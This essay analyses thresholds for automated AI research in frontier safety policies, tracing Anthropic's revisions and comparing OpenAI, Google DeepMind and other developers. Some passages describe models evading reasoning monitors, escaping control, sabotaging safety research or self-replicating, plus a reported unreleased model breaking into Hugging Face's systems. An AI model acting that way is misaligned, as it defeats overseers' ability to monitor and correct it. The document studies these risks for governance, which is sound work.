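#### Does automated research speed up AI?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI already does a significant part of AI research, but they deny that this lets progress accelerate without limit. Researchers also need data, computing power, money and sometimes contact with the physical world. They tend to crowd around popular ideas, and more workers would not necessarily change that.

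A simple calculation shows how much such limits matter. Suppose that a project takes ten weeks, of which researchers spend six reading, writing code and analysing results, and four waiting for experiments to run. If AI does the researchers' part ten times faster, the project takes 0.6 + 4 = 4.6 weeks and is 2.2 times faster overall. If AI does that part instantly, the project still takes four weeks, so it can never be more than 2.5 times faster. In general:

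speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

- f is the share of the original time that AI can shorten, here 0.6.
- s is how many times faster AI does that share, here 10.

AI might also shorten the computing time by choosing more informative experiments or writing more efficient code. If it halved that time, the project would take 0.6 + 2 = 2.6 weeks and be 3.8 times faster. But AI researchers also need processors to run on, so a company with a fixed supply would have fewer left for experiments. These limits make a large speed-up harder to reach, but a substantial one is still possible.

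The speed-up would not necessarily compound. Each improvement makes the next round of research faster, but the next improvement may also be harder to find. The table uses invented numbers to show how long four improvements of equal size would take. The first takes 12 months in every case.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research gets 1.5 times faster each round and problems 1.2 times harder | 12 | 9.6 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 35 months |
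| Research gets 1.2 times faster each round and problems 1.5 times harder | 12 | 15 | 18.8 | 23.4 | 69 months |
| No help from AI, and problems get 1.5 times harder each round | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40.5 | 98 months |

Progress accelerates only in the top row. In the middle row it slows, so there is no explosion, yet the fourth improvement still arrives more than two years earlier than it would without AI. The premise requires only that automated research makes AI improve faster than it otherwise would. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about an explosion are reasonable but do not refute the premise.

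#### Would other dangers arrive sooner?

Better AI research would not improve every other dangerous ability equally. Finding flaws in software is done on a computer, so better AI research could improve it quickly. Growing cells takes practice, equipment and time, and Hong and colleagues found that strong scores on biology tests did not translate into completed laboratory work. A model twice as good at answering questions about viruses might be only slightly more useful to a novice who keeps contaminating the samples.

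The premise also depends on progress carrying over from one field to another. Developers are trying to make models better at science, programming and working alone, and these abilities are useful for harmful projects too. If AI researchers only made chatbots cheaper, criminals might get the same help for less money. A more cautious version of the premise is that faster AI research would bring many dangerous abilities sooner, though nobody can predict well how much sooner. Even this version gives developers reason to worry if their safeguards are not ready.

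#### Do safeguards need lead time?

The evidence for this premise is better. Anthropic had its weapons protections ready for Claude Opus 4 partly because it had recognised, when it released the previous model, that the next might need them. But it took eleven months to apply them everywhere. From May 2025 until April 2026, its classifiers did not run on conversations through its human feedback platforms, where contractors rate a model's answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access.

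Some safeguards take longer still. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND considered it "currently not possible" to protect a model against top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers. Suppose a developer needs 12 months to build a safeguard and expects the danger it guards against in 18, leaving six months to spare. If research then doubles in speed, the danger arrives in nine months, three months before the safeguard is ready.

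AI could also speed up the safeguards, for example by writing better classifiers or finding security flaws before an attacker does. But a company also has to build secure facilities, vet its staff and negotiate with governments, and these things happen at human speed. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change the world gradually because institutions are slow, but that slowness would also delay the safeguards.

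#### Does the conclusion follow?

The premises do not require the AI to be general. A system that could improve AI models but could not draft a contract or follow a film would satisfy all of them, so the argument does replace AGI with something more specific.

The case for the research-team threshold is weaker on when companies should act. In the example with the late safeguard, a developer that began work only when research had doubled in speed would have started too late. The premises support having safeguards ready by the time AI reaches the threshold, which means starting on them earlier. They also do not establish which safeguards a company should adopt or how much acceleration counts as "dramatic".

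### Objections to the research-team threshold

A narrower system might cause a catastrophe first. Anthropic's models have come close to the threshold for known weapons before the one for replacing research teams. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having the abilities relevant to known weapons, but found that the model was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers. A company that relied only on a research-team threshold would have had no reason to protect that model.

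Developers can answer this objection by keeping separate thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks, as most developers with such policies already do, and treating automated research as an additional reason to act. The research-team threshold can then replace AGI as the sign of a broad change in the pace of AI, but it cannot serve as the single condition for all safety commitments.

Another objection is that a threshold based on "top research teams" would be reached too late. An AI system that cannot match the best team might still do the work of hundreds of ordinary engineers, and much of AI research consists of cleaning data, fixing code and running variations on earlier experiments. If those tasks took up half the time on a project and AI did them instantly, research would go twice as fast, even though AI still could not replace the top researchers.

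The phrase "or dramatically accelerate" partly answers this objection, because a company could reach the threshold without replacing anyone. Earlier markers would help more. A company could begin building safeguards when AI first completes week-long research tasks without help, or when it makes research 1.5 times faster, and require them to be in place by the time research is twice as fast. Tests alone may not supply these markers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that the company's best task-based tests of AI research had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. A company whose tests have saturated also has to look at the pace of its own research.

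Research outside AI may matter just as much. A system that did the work of a leading team of virologists could be catastrophic even if it contributed nothing to AI research. Anthropic evidently thinks the danger extends beyond its own field, since the argument it gave METR to review covered automated research in any field. A rule limited to AI research would miss the virology system, but extending it to every field would also cover less dangerous work, such as designing better batteries.

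A functional test would also work badly in some of these fields. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI cannot do the job of a medical researcher unless society lets it run large experiments on people, and they think society should refuse. An AI system could then know everything a top medical team knows without ever passing a test based on the work the AI does. AI research has fewer barriers of this kind, because the developer owns the computers and can decide what the AI may do.

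AI research therefore deserves its own threshold, because success there most directly produces better AI. Other fields need thresholds that reflect their particular dangers. Anthropic already has something like this for novel chemical and biological weapons, where it considers whether a model could replace the rare specialists that a well-funded team would need. It concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not. In an outside review, MCNAIR objected that the tests behind this judgment may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. A developer can compare its models with the AI researchers it employs, but for weapons science it has to rely on the few specialists it can recruit.

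## How Anthropic wrote and revised its research-team threshold

In its frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic judges automated AI research partly by comparison with its own staff. It has rewritten the research threshold several times. The current wording is in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and still appears to be in force. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, linked to that version on 12 November and found no entry on Anthropic's policy page later than the August Risk Report. Anthropic is considering another update to keep people in control of how it develops its models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

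### The teams and fields in the general wording

The threshold covers AI that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of "large, top-tier teams ...". A system that does the work of one good engineer would fall well short. The threshold applies only to fields where fast progress could threaten international security or quickly upset the global balance of power. Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself.

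Anthropic selects fields by what rapid progress in them could do to the world. It includes energy alongside weapons because a country whose AI found a much cheaper source of power could gain a large advantage over its rivals without building a bomb. Even work on better batteries could count if it moved fast enough.

In practice, Anthropic evaluates only AI research "for now", because it expects current systems to be strongest there, finds that field easier to assess than the others, and thinks faster AI research would bring the other dangers sooner. It says it will consider the threshold met "if" one of two conditions about AI research holds, not "only if". It could therefore still apply the general wording to, for example, a model that transformed missile design, but it has not committed to testing for such a model.

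### Replacing the staff or doubling the pace

One condition is met if Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. Because this depends on what the models *could* do, Anthropic cannot avoid meeting the condition by keeping a person nominally in charge of each project. But nobody can directly observe whether it is met while the staff are still at work, so somebody has to judge what would happen without them.

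The cost limit rules out models that could do the work only at an extremely high price. If the staff cost $1 billion a year, models that could replace them for $5 billion would qualify, but models that cost $20 billion would not. If the price of running the $20 billion models fell by three-quarters, they would qualify with no change in their capabilities.

Replacing the "entire set" of researchers is a demanding requirement, since models that could do 95% of the jobs would not meet it. Anthropic's researchers already work with Claude, so the models would also have to match what people and AI achieve together. As researchers hand over routine tasks, they keep the work that AI does worst, and whether models can replace them depends on that work.

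The other condition concerns acceleration, and Anthropic can meet it without being able to replace anyone. It has three parts:

- Pace: Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve at twice the baseline rate. The baseline is the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, or the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help, whichever is higher.
- Cause: it is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
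- Direction: if the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

This is a functional test, because it concerns AI's effect on the pace of work. It mostly tests an observed effect, but it also relies on two estimates. One is how fast the field would have moved without AI, which nobody can observe. The other is a forecast, which the word "expect" allows Anthropic to act on. Anthropic did so on 10 November, when it told investors that it had met the threshold on the basis of future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner notes that a company that waited for benchmarks to confirm the change could decide too late.

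The standard of proof also varies between the parts. For the cause, automation need only *plausibly* explain the doubling, so Anthropic cannot avoid the condition merely by raising doubts about that explanation. The standard is higher for the direction, because further acceleration has to seem *likely*, and enough doubt about it would leave the condition unmet.

### Why twice the pace means 81 times the scale

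Anthropic defines a doubled rate as two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. It illustrates this with effective scale-up, which is the growth in computing power used for training multiplied by the growth in algorithmic efficiency (how much a developer gets out of each unit of computing). If both triple in a baseline year, the effective scale-up is 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a company progressing at double the rate would reach 81 in one year.

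It is tempting to double 9 and get 18, but growth of this kind multiplies from year to year. In general:

scale-up in one year = g^k

- g is the scale-up in a baseline year, here 9.
- k is the pace compared with the baseline. A pace of 1.5 gives 27, and a pace of 2 gives 81.

The same total can come from different sources, as the following variations on Anthropic's example show.

| What changes during the year | Growth in compute | Growth in efficiency | Effective scale-up | Pace |
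|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3× | 3× | 9× | 1 |
| Researchers find two years' worth of efficiency gains | 3× | 9× | 27× | 1.5 |
| Researchers find three years' worth of efficiency gains | 3× | 27× | 81× | 2 |
| The company buys far more processors | 27× | 3× | 81× | 2 |

If computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, researchers have to find efficiency gains three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. Doubling their productivity would not be enough, even if all the extra productivity turned into better algorithms. Anthropic similarly warns that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double progress. In the last row of the table, the company reaches 81 by spending money, with no contribution from AI researchers, which is why the condition needs a part about causes.

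The figures of 3 and 9 are only an illustration. The condition refers to AI capabilities in aggregate, and the policy does not specify how Anthropic must measure them.

### What counts as a highly capable model

Anthropic does not use the term AGI in the policy. The nearest equivalent is a "highly capable" model, defined as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic also uses this label to decide when a heavily redacted Risk Report needs outside review and when certain promises about competitors apply.

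The definition works well for the replacement condition, since a given model either can or cannot help to replace the staff. It works badly for acceleration, because the pace of progress is a property of a company over a period of time, not of a single model.

This difficulty arose in practice in November, when Anthropic said in a filing that it had met the threshold. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, said that the company did not consider that model to have met it, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. If both are, Anthropic may have met its threshold without having a highly capable model. One of its promises about competitors allows for this, because it also applies when Anthropic "will imminently develop" such a model. The rule on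 outside review has no similar wording, so on a strict reading it would not apply until a Risk Report covered a model that had itself crossed the threshold.

### From self-replication to the pace of progress

The changes to the threshold are easiest to follow in order.

| Date | Version | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | A model can replicate and adapt by itself |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | A model can significantly advance AI development. Self-replication becomes a checkpoint |
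| March 2025 | 2.1 | Two separate levels: automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically accelerating effective scaling |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | AI fits two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | 3.1 | Models could replace the research staff, or progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | As in April, but progress must also be twice as fast as the AI-free record |

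The 2023 policy had no threshold for AI research. The closest was a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to copy itself to other computers, acquire resources and keep running without human help. Anthropic later explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. In October 2024 it decided that self-replication at the level it had first considered did not call for stronger safeguards. Instead, Anthropic would do more testing and speed up its preparations if a model reached a checkpoint.

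Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in the same update. It worried that AI research could outpace its ability to deal with new risks, and it thought that automating this research might give early warning of automation in other fields. It also stopped tying its thresholds to tests named in advance, because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Instead, it had to argue that a model was far enough below a threshold. Anthropic admitted that it had replaced some of the specified autonomy tasks before updating the policy, though it believed the replacements were better.

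In March 2025 Anthropic divided the research threshold into two levels, which let it require different safeguards for each. The lower level was full automation of entry-level AI research, and the upper level was a dramatic acceleration in effective scaling. A model that could do everything a new recruit does, such as running experiments that someone else has designed, might reach the lower level long before it changed the pace of the whole field.

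On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but wrote that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0 and dropped the entry-level test. The new test was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

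Readers noticed that this could mean either that AI doubles the rate at which AI capabilities improve or that it doubles researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) settled on the rate of improvement. That is usually harder to double, as in the efficiency example, where twice the gains produce only 1.5 times the pace.

Anthropic said on its website that the April update did not significantly change the substance of the policy, although the policy's changelog mentions "some substantive changes" to the threshold. One of them changed the baseline for measuring progress from a fixed period in the past, used in February, to the progress Anthropic would expect today if AI were not contributing. The new baseline has to be estimated, whereas anyone could look up the old one.

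### The problem of flat progress

Under this new baseline, the overall pace of progress could stay the same, or even fall, and still be twice what it would have been without AI. This could happen if AI sped up research enormously while other sources of progress dried up, for example because good ideas became harder to find or the supply of processors stopped growing.

Anthropic decided in July that this should not count. If slowdowns from other causes kept cancelling out the help from AI, there could be a strong argument for expecting the trend to continue at the same speed, whereas the threshold is meant to capture the beginning of dramatic recursive self-improvement. The company acknowledged that this beginning "has proven difficult to operationalize".

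Anthropic made two changes to the April threshold. Progress now has to be twice as fast as both the rate expected without AI and the fastest AI-free progress recorded over at least three model generations, a minimum that prevents one unusually good release from setting the record. The trend also has to seem "likely to lead" to more acceleration, whereas in April it was enough that it "could lead" to more.

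The April version required a pace of at least 2 × C, where C is the pace expected without AI. The July version requires at least the greater of 2 × C and 2 × F, where F is the fastest pace on record without AI. The table applies both versions to an imaginary index of AI capabilities, in points per year.

| Situation | C | F | Actual pace | Needed in April | Needed in July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
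| Other sources of progress halve | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 (met) | 20 (not met) |
| Other sources weaken slightly | 8 | 10 | 17 | 16 (met) | 20 (not met) |
| Other sources hold steady | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 (met) | 20 (met) |
| A building boom adds computing power | 14 | 10 | 24 | 28 (not met) | 28 (not met) |

The top row is Anthropic's case of flat progress. The second row matters more because progress has sped up by 70% over the record, and most of the speed comes from AI. That was fast enough to meet the threshold under the April wording, but it has not been since July. The July version never requires less progress than the April one.

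Anthropic's answer to the flat case is reasonable if the worry is that new dangers will arrive before safeguards are ready, because at an unchanged pace a developer has as much time to prepare as before. But the July wording departs from the general description of the threshold. In the top row, AI has doubled what the research teams achieve, which many people would call dramatically accelerating their work. The pace could also rise suddenly. If a shortage of processors were holding progress back and new factories opened, the pace might jump from 10 to 20 within a year, even though AI was no more capable than before. A company that waited for the jump would have ignored its best warning, which was that AI had already doubled what its research teams achieve.

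The record is also hard to define because Anthropic has to decide when AI's contribution to research became significant. Progress before that point can raise the record, and therefore the pace that counts as a doubling. According to Zinner, the August Risk Report expressed fair confidence that a speed-up in 2025 came from factors other than AI. If that period counts as free of AI and had a pace of 14 on the imaginary index, Anthropic would need a pace of 28, instead of 20, to meet the condition.

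### Learning from experience or moving the line

Anthropic presents its revisions as the result of experience. When it announced version 3.0, it wrote that it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years. A less generous reading is that Anthropic changes the threshold whenever its models get close to meeting it.

The timing supports this suspicion. Anthropic dropped the entry-level test two weeks after admitting that it could barely rule out that a model had met it. It made the acceleration condition stricter on 8 July, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Similarly, in May 2025, the month Anthropic first applied its stricter security standard, to Claude Opus 4, it excluded sophisticated insiders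 from the attackers the standard was supposed to stop. It argued that theft by the few employees capable of it would not significantly affect the risk.

However, timing is weak evidence of motive, because a company also learns most about a threshold when a model comes close to it. Nobody needed to know in 2023 what to conclude if AI doubled researchers' output and progress stayed flat, but this had become a practical question by 2026.

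Not every revision postponed the trigger. In 2024 Anthropic added its first research threshold. The April 2026 baseline could have been easier to reach than February's, since progress without AI might by then have fallen below its 2018–2024 pace. And although Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not met the entry-level test, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model, which was close to what the old policy would have required if the model had met it.

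The strongest evidence against evasion is that Anthropic declared in November that it had met the stricter version, on the basis of models it had not yet built. This evidence is weaker because Anthropic was not alone in thinking so. METR had published its review five days earlier, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a comment by METR's Ajeya Cotra that the threshold for dramatic acceleration looked as if it had already been crossed. Anthropic had also given up its earlier pledge to pause without adequate safeguards, so meeting the threshold had fewer consequences for the company. Still, it had warned investors on 2 November, before METR's review appeared, that it might soon meet the threshold.

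*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, notes that the company could always revise the policy, but concedes that outsiders could easily think it was a binding commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company will not keep in practice. GovAI also worries that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

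Of the two main revisions of 2026, removing the entry-level test is harder to defend than the July change. Anthropic's argument about flat progress would be just as good if no model were near the threshold, so the July change seems to reflect something the company learned, even if it went further than the argument required. The entry-level test was handled differently from the one for biological weapons. Anthropic added the protections when it could not rule out that a model would help novices make such weapons, but when it could not confidently rule out that a model could do an entry-level researcher's job, it published a report and then removed the test. The current policy has no earlier marker in its place, though Anthropic writes that it "may be sensible" to add one.

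Anthropic publishes each version of the policy and a log of the changes, so outsiders can see that the wording has changed, but not what difference the change made. Anthropic could show this by stating, in the first Risk Report after each revision, whether its models would have crossed the threshold under the old wording. In August 2026, that would have meant comparing the pace of progress with C alone, a figure Anthropic already had to estimate for the new version.

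## How OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers set comparable thresholds

In METR's December 2025 comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the twelve policies had a trigger for automated AI research: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Magic. These companies are concerned about much the same danger but measure it differently, so the same model might oblige one of them to act but not another.

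### Which OpenAI rules are in force

OpenAI's thresholds are in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Astra looked as if it might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said more cautiously that the company "will evolve" the framework and needs a broader approach that builds on it.

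OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of its Preparedness Framework by early December. OpenAI (2026) still rated Astra under the framework in the model's system card, which it updated on 29 September. The 2025 thresholds therefore seem to be in force.

### An assistant for every researcher

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for what the company calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower level, High, if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with those researchers' 2024 baseline.

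Measuring against a fixed year keeps the baseline from drifting. Suppose each of four successive models makes researchers 15% more productive than the one before. Each gain seems small, but together they raise output by 75%. A company that compared each model only with its predecessor might never notice that it had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI does not state how much an assistant would increase a researcher's output. Suppose that in 2024 a researcher finished four experiments a month alone and seven with the help of a mid-career engineer. A model that raised the number from four to seven would then be at the High level. But the definition includes no such measurement, and reconstructing one for 2024 would be difficult now. The "automated research intern" that OpenAI announced in September, described in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Pogorelec, 2026), does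 not settle the question either, because an intern is junior to a mid-career engineer but might have as much impact if it were fast enough.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, in the newsletter ailabwatch, judged that the High level is not too high because models below it "aren't scary in this category". That fits OpenAI's stated aim of having made significant progress, by the time a model reaches High, on the safety research and security it will need at the next level. OpenAI has kept an early marker of the kind that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 along with its entry-level test.

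However, OpenAI's only requirement specific to self-improvement at this marker is security controls that meet its High standard. At the High level for cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misuse before release and against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use. Omitting the internal-use safeguards for self-improvement is strange, because a research assistant works inside the company. OpenAI does list a report on safeguards against misalignment as a potential response if a model can also carry out long sequences of harmful actions without direction.

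METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers writing their first policy, requires more. Before using a model that can automate AI research, even internally, a developer would have to publish a plan for ensuring that alignment techniques keep pace with the model's abilities, and make a reasoned case that the model would not, for example, sabotage safety research. The template leaves the threshold blank, so a developer could set it well above OpenAI's High level.

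### A superhuman agent or a fifth of the time

A model reaches OpenAI's higher level, Critical, when it is capable of recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two signs is enough. The early sign is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The late sign is a generation of improvement, such as the step from the o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that speed sustained for several months.

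The framework gives four weeks as an example of the shortened time for a new generation of models, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. If "several months" means three, OpenAI could go through three generations before it confirmed the indicator, and that progress would have taken 60 weeks at the 2024 pace. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, and a company that relied on it alone would find out very late that it had crossed the threshold.

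The superhuman agent is supposed to give earlier warning, but OpenAI leaves the phrase undefined. It does not say whether the agent must outperform the average research scientist or the best one in the world, or whether an agent that is excellent at running experiments but mediocre at choosing them would qualify. It also sets no limit on running costs, so an agent that needed a whole data centre to do one person's work could count.

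OpenAI's speed test, set at five times the 2024 pace of progress, is also far more demanding than Anthropic's, which requires a doubling. On Anthropic's illustrative figures, a year at double the pace multiplies effective scale by 81, and a year at five times the pace would multiply it by 9⁵, or 59,049. The two companies measure progress differently, so these figures are only a rough guide to the size of the gap. Under OpenAI's test, a developer could work at four times its 2024 pace for years and stay at the High level, provided it had no superhuman agent.

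Once a model reaches Critical, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It may be easier to promise a halt when the condition is so remote. Anthropic, by contrast, says it has already met its threshold, which has milder consequences.

In September, OpenAI wrote that "Fully autonomous RSI [recursive self-improvement] is not happening today", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. This suggests that the company does not believe it has a Critical model. The statement is not quite a formal finding, because the threshold depends on what a model is *capable* of, and OpenAI might have a capable model that it has chosen not to use that way.

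### OpenAI's separate levels for regulators

OpenAI has another set of levels in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published on 28 May 2026 to meet its obligations under Californian and European rules. The framework treats self-improvement as one possible cause of loss of control, and sorts models into three tiers by comparing them with human experts. At tier 2, a model's impact is "broadly equivalent to an expert human executing complex, sustained tasks". At tier 3, a model is better than the most expert humans at most complex projects and can work alone for long periods.

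Both tiers also involve stealth. A tier 2 model can reliably evade detection, including by people or programs that monitor its written reasoning. At tier 3, monitoring can no longer rule out that the model is escaping control. A model that did an expert's research with every step visible would have the skill for tier 2 but not the stealth. It is unclear how OpenAI would rate such a model here, though the model could well be High under the Preparedness Framework.

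When it published the newer Governance Framework, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. But OpenAI presents the Governance Framework as its official framework under California's law, which requires developers to follow what they publish. Its tiers mention neither the mid-career assistant nor the fivefold speed-up. It also applies mainly to OpenAI's released models and covers internal use only in some cases that involve getting around oversight, although automated research could begin months before a release.

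One reassuring part of the Governance Framework is OpenAI's statement that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. The same rule led Anthropic to protect Claude Opus 4.

### Google DeepMind's two research levels

Google DeepMind builds its Frontier Safety Framework around "critical capability levels", at which a model without mitigations might pose a "heightened risk of severe harm". Version 3.0, which METR included in its comparison, has separate levels for misuse, misalignment and machine-learning research. The research category has one level for acceleration and another for automation.

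AI reaches the acceleration level when its use makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level when it can fully do the work of any Google research team focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost. AI could speed up progress enough to reach the acceleration level without replacing anyone, and it could replace a team without speeding up progress if experiments still had to wait for processors.

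The word "any" can be read in two ways. The natural reading is that the AI could replace whichever team Google picked, but someone might also argue that one replaceable team is enough. Suppose Google has 50 such teams, and a model can replace only the one that cleans training data. The model has reached the level on the second reading, but on the first it would also have to be able to replace the other 49. Anthropic's phrase "entire set" avoids this ambiguity about its own staff.

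Google requires the AI's cost to be comparable to that of the staff who would do the same work, which is stricter than Anthropic's limit of five times the cost of the staff. If a team costs $10 million a year and AI can do its work for $30 million, the AI is within Anthropic's limit but well above Google's. The stricter limit delays the trigger until the AI is cheaper. The delay matters less if prices fall quickly, but a rich company or government might pay three times as much for research it could not get otherwise.

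### Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI

The other large developers wrote less about the subject, at least in the policies that METR compared. Some may have changed their policies since.

Microsoft treats AI research as part of "advanced autonomy" and rates models as low, medium, high or critical. It uses qualitative thresholds because they offer "important flexibility". This is useful while the science is still developing, but it makes it hard for an outsider to show that Microsoft has rated a model too low.

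Amazon has a critical capability threshold for automated AI research and development. It promises "appropriate safeguards" when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. If Amazon took "demonstrate" literally, inconclusive tests would not oblige it to act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both treated such uncertainty as a reason for caution.

Amazon and xAI also had conditions for halting deployment but none for halting development. Refusing to release a model removes most of the risk that customers will use it to develop weapons, but much less of the risk from automated research, because the developer can still use the unreleased model to build the next one.

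Meta's policy covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, and xAI's covered malicious use and loss of control. Neither listed automated AI research as a separate danger, so a Meta model that doubled the pace of the company's research would not have crossed any threshold for that reason. Meta did promise to stop developing a model that reached its critical level for weapons or cyberattacks if the company could not reduce the risk.

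### Magic and the 50% score

Magic's 2024 AGI Readiness Policy set a much simpler threshold, a score of more than 50% on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems from online contests. Once one of its models passed that score, Magic would have to put in place proper tests for the dangers it had listed, including automated AI research, before developing its models much further. Passing the threshold did not in itself mean that a model was dangerous.

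The test suited a small company because it was cheap to run, anyone could repeat it, and it didn't require an estimate of what researchers would have achieved without AI. METR's template uses LiveCodeBench in the same way, as one possible early warning that a developer needs more thorough tests, and warns that simple benchmarks are only an approximate guide to risky abilities.

The best models were already close to Magic's 50% threshold when Magic set it. METR's template gives a score of 48.8% for Anthropic's original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024. The reasoning models that followed scored well above 50%, and the score soon stopped distinguishing the most advanced systems from ordinary ones. A company could still use it to decide when to begin serious testing, but not to judge how close a model was to automating research.

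LiveCodeBench also changes over time, because its maintainers add new problems to test models on material they didn't see in training. The 48.8% score came from problems published between April and June 2024, with one attempt at each. A 50% threshold has no fixed meaning unless the policy also specifies the dates of the problems and the number of attempts.

### The thresholds compared

| Developer | Wording of the threshold | Kind of test | Baseline year | Evidence named | Safeguard attached |
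|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Equivalent to "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" for every researcher | Functional | 2024 | No specific measure | Security controls at the High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | "A superhuman research-scientist agent", or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time | Capability threshold for the agent, functional for the speed | 2024 for the speed, none for the agent | Time between generations, sustained for several months | Halt development until Critical-standard safeguards are specified |
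| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI use makes AI progress substantially faster | Functional | Past progress | Rate of AI progress | Security and deployment mitigations |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do the work of any team improving AI at comparable cost | Mixed | None | Comparison with the team's work and cost | Security and deployment mitigations |
| Anthropic | Models could replace all research staff, or AI doubles the pace of progress | Mixed | No fixed year | Overall pace of AI progress | Outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports, among others |
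| Microsoft | Advanced autonomy, including AI research | Capability threshold | None | Capability assessment | Mitigations suited to the rating |
| Amazon | Automated AI research and development | Capability threshold | None | Evaluations | "Appropriate safeguards" |
| Magic (2024) | More than 50% on LiveCodeBench | Capability threshold | None | Benchmark score | Full tests for dangerous abilities |
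| Meta and xAI | No separate threshold for AI research | – | – | – | – |

### A model that triples coding output

Suppose that a developer's new model triples the rate at which its researchers produce code, and that AI progress at the company becomes 30% faster than in 2024. Suppose also that progress without AI would have stayed at its 2024 pace. The two figures are compatible because coding is only part of the work. If coding took seven weeks of a 20-week project, the model cuts it to 2.3 weeks, and the project takes 15.3 weeks. Researchers still choose the experiments and interpret the results, and the model could not replace any team.

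If every developer had this model, their policies would give different answers:

- OpenAI would probably have to treat it as High. Tripled coding output is at least as much as one assistant would add. If "impact" means progress, the question is whether an assistant for every researcher would have sped things up by more than 30%, and it might not have, since research also waits for processors. The model is nowhere near Critical, because a generation would take about 15 weeks and not four.
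- Google DeepMind would have to decide whether 30% is "substantially" faster. It probably isn't, though the word leaves room for argument. The automation level is out of reach while every team still needs its people.
- Anthropic's threshold would not be met, since 1.3 is well short of 2 and the staff are still essential.
- Microsoft's rating would depend on how much the model can do alone, which its effect on coding output does not reveal.
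- Amazon would probably find that the model falls short, because people still direct the research.
- Magic's trigger would almost certainly have gone off long before, since a model this useful to programmers would solve more than half of the contest problems of 2024.
- Meta and xAI would have no threshold for AI research to apply.

The order changes if the model improves enough to raise the pace to 2.5 times that of 2024, and Anthropic's conditions about the cause and direction of the change also hold. Anthropic's threshold is then met, and Google would find it hard to deny a substantial acceleration. OpenAI is still at High, with the same security controls it needed at 1.3 times, unless it has a superhuman agent. OpenAI's speed test would require a halt only if the pace reached five times that of 2024 and stayed there for months.

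### What this means for coordination

A shared threshold could reassure a developer that its rivals would also pause to build safeguards. In its November essay, OpenAI complained of making "consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". The thresholds in the table do not give developers comparable standards.

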